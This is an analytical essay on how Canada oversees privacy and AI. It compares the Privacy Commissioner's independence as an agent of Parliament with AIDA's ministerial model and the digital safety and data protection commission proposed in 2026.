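The Privacy Act, the law on how federal institutions handle personal information, sets the terms of the Privacy Commissioner's job. The cabinet picks a candidate after consulting the leaders of the recognized parties in Parliament, but the House of Commons and the Senate must both approve the appointment by resolution. The Commissioner serves for seven years, and the cabinet can end the term early only for cause and at the request of both Houses. The Commissioner reports to Parliament every year and can send it a special report on anything too urgent to wait.

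These rules leave room for politics in the choice, since a government with a majority in the Commons can usually win the vote there. They matter more once the Privacy Commissioner is in office, because a minister who dislikes an investigation cannot replace the Commissioner without persuading the cabinet and both Houses that there is good cause. Under clause 33 of AIDA, the Minister, acting alone, could have replaced the AI and Data Commissioner without giving a reason.

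Agents of Parliament do not usually regulate companies. In *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* (2026), the business law firm McCarthy Tétrault counts nine such agents, including the Auditor General and the Chief Electoral Officer, and notes that only the Privacy Commissioner directly oversees the private sector.

### Independence with little power

The Privacy Commissioner's authority over business comes from the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) of 2000. Under PIPEDA the Commissioner works much like an ombudsman, investigating complaints, publishing findings and recommending changes. If a company refuses, the Commissioner can neither fine it nor order it to comply, but can go to court.

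That can take years. In 2019 the Commissioner reported that Facebook had broken the law in the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained users' data through an app. Facebook disputed the findings, and the Federal Court of Appeal ruled in the Commissioner's favour only in 2024. An investigation of OpenAI began in 2023, after a complaint that the company had used personal information without consent, and led to a critical report in 2026.

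AIDA provided for binding orders and fines, but its commissioner could have used these powers only if the Minister delegated them, which might never have happened. Companies can ignore an independent office that only makes recommendations, but a minister cannot easily silence it.

Parliament can give a regulator both independence and the power to issue orders. The privacy part of Bill C-27 would have let the Privacy Commissioner issue orders while remaining an agent of Parliament. Critics had complained that PIPEDA lacked "real teeth", and Scassa described the change as part of the general evolution of regulation. In 2022 the government was willing to let an official it could not direct give orders to companies about privacy, but it did not offer the same arrangement for AI.

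### Scassa's alternatives

At the end of her article, Scassa asked the government to consider several ways of overseeing AI, some of which did not need a new body. An independent agency could run the kind of scheme AIDA set out, or an existing agency could take it on. The government could also give more money and new powers to the competition, privacy and human rights commissioners, whose work covers the whole economy. And it could give regulators in transport, health and finance more authority to monitor high-risk AI in their fields and to experiment with tools such as sandboxes.

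AIDA took its prohibited grounds of discrimination from the Canadian Human Rights Act, so the Minister would have policed biased output using concepts that the Canadian Human Rights Commission already applied. The Commission deals with complaints after the event, but Scassa suggested that Parliament could have given it a clearer and more proactive role. That might have meant, for example, checking hiring software before employers relied on it. The Commission's jurisdiction is limited, however, because the Canadian Human Rights Act covers the federal government and federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines, while most employers come under provincial law.

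Bill C-27 would have left personal data with the Privacy Commissioner and put anonymized data used in AI under the Minister. A company that trained a model on its customers' records would have answered to the Commissioner for the original records and to the Minister once it had removed the identifying details. AIDA did not define anonymized data, although the privacy part of the same bill did. Scassa expected both overlaps and gaps. Giving the whole task to a better-funded Privacy Commissioner would have avoided this change of regulator.

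The proposal for sector regulators fits less well with Scassa's complaint about independence. Her examples of government bodies already working on AI include Transport Canada and Health Canada, which are departments under ministers, like ISED. Their ministers are not responsible for building up the Canadian AI industry, so the conflict of interest would probably be smaller, but they could still direct their departments. This option therefore addresses her objection about ISED's economic mandate much better than her objection about tenure.

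Scassa did not specify who should appoint the head of an independent agency, how long the term should be, or the grounds for removal. She also did not call for an agent of Parliament, although several committee witnesses later did. Her standard is less demanding than theirs, and a cabinet-appointed body could in principle meet it.

### The commission proposed in 2026

The government proposed such a body in June 2026, but it would take over some of the Privacy Commissioner's work. Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the culture minister introduced on 10 June, would regulate social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced a new privacy law for business five days later. Bill C-36 would rename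 the body the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada and put it in charge of that law. The Privacy Commissioner would keep only the Privacy Act, which covers the federal government's own handling of personal information.

Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) points out that the bill does not revive AIDA and contains no stand-alone rules for AI. The commission would still do some of the work that AIDA gave to the Minister. Under Bill C-34, companies would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content, and arrange for intervention when a user is in crisis. Under Bill C-36, they would have to be open about automated systems that make significant decisions about people. No regulator would have AIDA's general task of overseeing high-impact systems across the economy.

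The cabinet would appoint the commission's five members and designate one of them as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. According to Geist's *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, that commissioner and at least one other member would lead a division that imposes penalties and reviews decisions. Bill C-27 had given those tasks to a tribunal outside the regulator. The commission could make binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue. The most serious offences would carry fines of up to $25 million or 5%. Officials expected the commission to take about 18 months to set up.

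Bill C-34 moved faster through Parliament than Bill C-36. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* reports that the Canadian Heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on C-34, starting the week of 16 November 2026. The Parliament of Canada website still listed C-36 at second reading in late August. On 26 October, Geist's *A Fall Update on Where Things Stand on Canadian Digital Policy Reforms* (2026) listed privacy reform among the subjects then under debate.

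The commission would be more independent than AIDA's commissioner but less so than the Privacy Commissioner. It would have stronger powers of its own than either.

| | Departmental official (AIDA as introduced) | Cabinet-appointed commission (Bills C-34 and C-36) | Agent of Parliament (Privacy Commissioner today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Minister may designate a senior ISED official | Cabinet appoints five members and designates one to lead on privacy | Cabinet appoints, with the approval of both Houses |
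| Tenure | None in the role | Members have a term of office; the privacy lead has no fixed term in that role | Seven years; removal only for cause and at the request of both Houses |
| Reporting line | To the Minister | To Parliament through a minister | Directly to Parliament |
| Powers over companies | Whatever the Minister delegates, including orders to stop using a system | Binding orders and monetary penalties | Investigation, recommendations and court applications |
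| Rule-making | None; Minister and cabinet make regulations | Commission and cabinet both make regulations under Bill C-34 | None; cabinet makes regulations |

### How close the commission would be to the AI minister

Scassa worried about AIDA partly because the minister enforcing it would also be promoting the industry. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* raises the same concern about the new commission, which it says "reports directly to" Solomon, a minister whose job includes attracting foreign AI investors.

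The bills do not settle which minister will be responsible. Under Bill C-34, it is whichever minister the cabinet designates, or the Minister of Canadian Heritage if it designates nobody. Bill C-36, the *Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, has its own clause on an order designating a minister. The cabinet could choose Solomon, which is plausible, at least for the privacy side, because he sponsored the privacy bill. But OpenMedia treats the choice as settled when the cabinet has yet to make it and could later change it.

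McCarthy Tétrault concedes that the new privacy commissioner would be less independent than the present one, whoever the minister is. The cabinet would have more control over appointment and dismissal, the commissioner would report through the minister, and the minister could direct some of the commissioner's actions. The lack of a fixed term recalls AIDA's proposed commissioner. Bill C-34 has a clause on how long members of the commission serve, but if the role of privacy commissioner has no term of its own, the cabinet might be able to give the role to another member after an unwelcome decision, while the former privacy commissioner stayed on the commission.

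Unlike under AIDA, the whole cabinet would make the appointment. Samir Chhabra, an ISED official, had similarly stressed to the industry committee that members of the tribunal in Bill C-27 would not be "ministerial appointees", according to openparliament.ca. Involving the cabinet makes it harder for one minister to install a favourite, but it offers little protection when the whole government wants the same thing, such as a larger AI industry.

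OpenMedia also objects to section 77 of Bill C-36, which directs the commission to consider economic growth, competition, innovation and trade agreements when it enforces the law. Under AIDA, those interests would have influenced the regulator through ISED's mandate. Bill C-36 would make them part of the regulator's own instructions, so moving it out of an economic department would not remove them. However, OpenMedia mentions only some of the factors. McCarthy Tétrault's longer list includes the best interests of children and the sensitivity of the information, and neither account suggests that economic growth must take priority.

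### The dispute over lost independence

Officials said the government wants a single commission so that Canadians dealing with companies about children's safety or personal data have one body to go to. In *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*, Taylor (2026) reports that Solomon also said people had called for years for a standalone technology regulator with stronger powers.

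In a Canadian Press story of 11 July 2026, carried by the radio station CJME, Scassa accepted that the government probably saw overlaps between digital issues and wanted to handle them in "a single shop". But she thought it was also likely concerned that the Privacy Commissioner, as an agent of Parliament, was hard to direct. She said the government could have "much more" control over the new commission's approach and policy. She inferred this motive, but the difference in control follows from how the two offices work.

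The harms she listed in that interview were mostly practical. She feared the government would squander the experience and international reputation that the Privacy Commissioner's office had built up, and she said that handing its work to a body that did not yet exist would bring "a period of chaos" for privacy rights. She also wrote a blog post on the bill, "Canada's new privacy reform bill (Bill C-36): renovation or demolition?", which OpenMedia cites. Her position is consistent with her 2023 article, in which she wanted the government to give the Privacy Commissioner more power and money.

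Geist's main objection was that the change was "a serious downgrade in independence", because the Privacy Commissioner answers to the legislature and not to a minister. He also argued that the government should have consulted the public at length before making the change. As far as he could tell, no comparable democracy gives responsibility for private-sector privacy to a body that also polices online harms. Britain, Australia and the members of the European Union all have separate regulators for the two.

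That comparison concerns the mixing of tasks more than the method of appointment. A regulator could be well protected from ministers or badly exposed to them, whether it handles only privacy or has a second task. European law lets governments appoint the heads of data protection authorities, provided that those authorities take no instructions. Cabinet appointment would therefore be easier to defend in Europe than a minister's power to direct the commissioner. The European rules matter to Canada because it relies on a European decision that its privacy protection is adequate, which lets companies receive personal data from Europe easily. Geist asked whether the change would put that decision at risk.

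Other experts were also uneasy. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who holds a research chair at the University of Ottawa, supported strong regulators but called the merger a big mistake. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the same university, described the move to a government-appointed commission as "troubling". Scassa and Geist also teach there, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks. But a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia also criticized the change in the Law Bytes interview *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada’s Privacy Commissioner*. Antoine Guilmain, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, said in Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul* that the change had surprised the whole field.

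Taylor Owen of McGill University was less concerned, telling The Canadian Press that a powerful regulator "might be what we need" for the largest companies in the world. But he was defending the commission's power, and most of the critics also wanted a strong regulator. A minister's ability to tell a regulator when to act matters more when the regulator has more power over companies.

### Does a business regulator need to answer to Parliament?

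McCarthy Tétrault offers the best argument for accepting less independence. It says agents of Parliament traditionally exist so that someone can scrutinize the government itself, which the Privacy Commissioner would still do under the Privacy Act. A regulator of private companies needs less independence from the government, and it might enforce the law more coherently if it handled related digital issues together.

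This argument supports the government's position on AIDA. AIDA exempted federal institutions, so the AI and Data Commissioner would never have investigated a department. If scrutiny of government is the main reason to create an agent of Parliament, the witnesses who wanted one for AIDA were asking for more than the bill required. The argument does not weaken Scassa's own request for an independent agency, because she was concerned that the Minister had an interest in the success of the companies under investigation. A government can have such an interest even when it is not under investigation itself.

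The government also buys AI. Scassa read AIDA as imposing duties on a supplier that sold a system to a federal institution, but not on the institution itself. An order against the supplier could have disrupted a department's work or embarrassed the minister who had approved the purchase, so the regulator would have needed some distance from the government even in a case that was formally about a private company.

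Scassa also criticized AIDA's exemptions, which covered everything under the control of the defence minister and the heads of two intelligence agencies, even systems with no military or security purpose. She gave the example of a hiring tool that National Defence had bought, citing a Globe and Mail report in which the Privacy Commissioner said that the department had skirted federal rules. If Parliament had later brought such systems under AIDA, the regulator would have needed the Privacy Commissioner's protections by McCarthy Tétrault's own reasoning.

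The case of Clearview AI, a New York company, shows how hard it can be to separate oversight of business from oversight of government. Clearview offered its facial recognition service to Canadian police, and Canadian privacy authorities found that it had collected billions of facial images unlawfully. The Privacy Commissioner can now investigate both a company that sells such a service and the federal police who use it, although under different laws. Under Bill C-36, the commission would investigate the company and the Privacy Commissioner would investigate the police. In 2023, Scassa praised Quebec for reforming its public-sector and private-sector privacy laws together.
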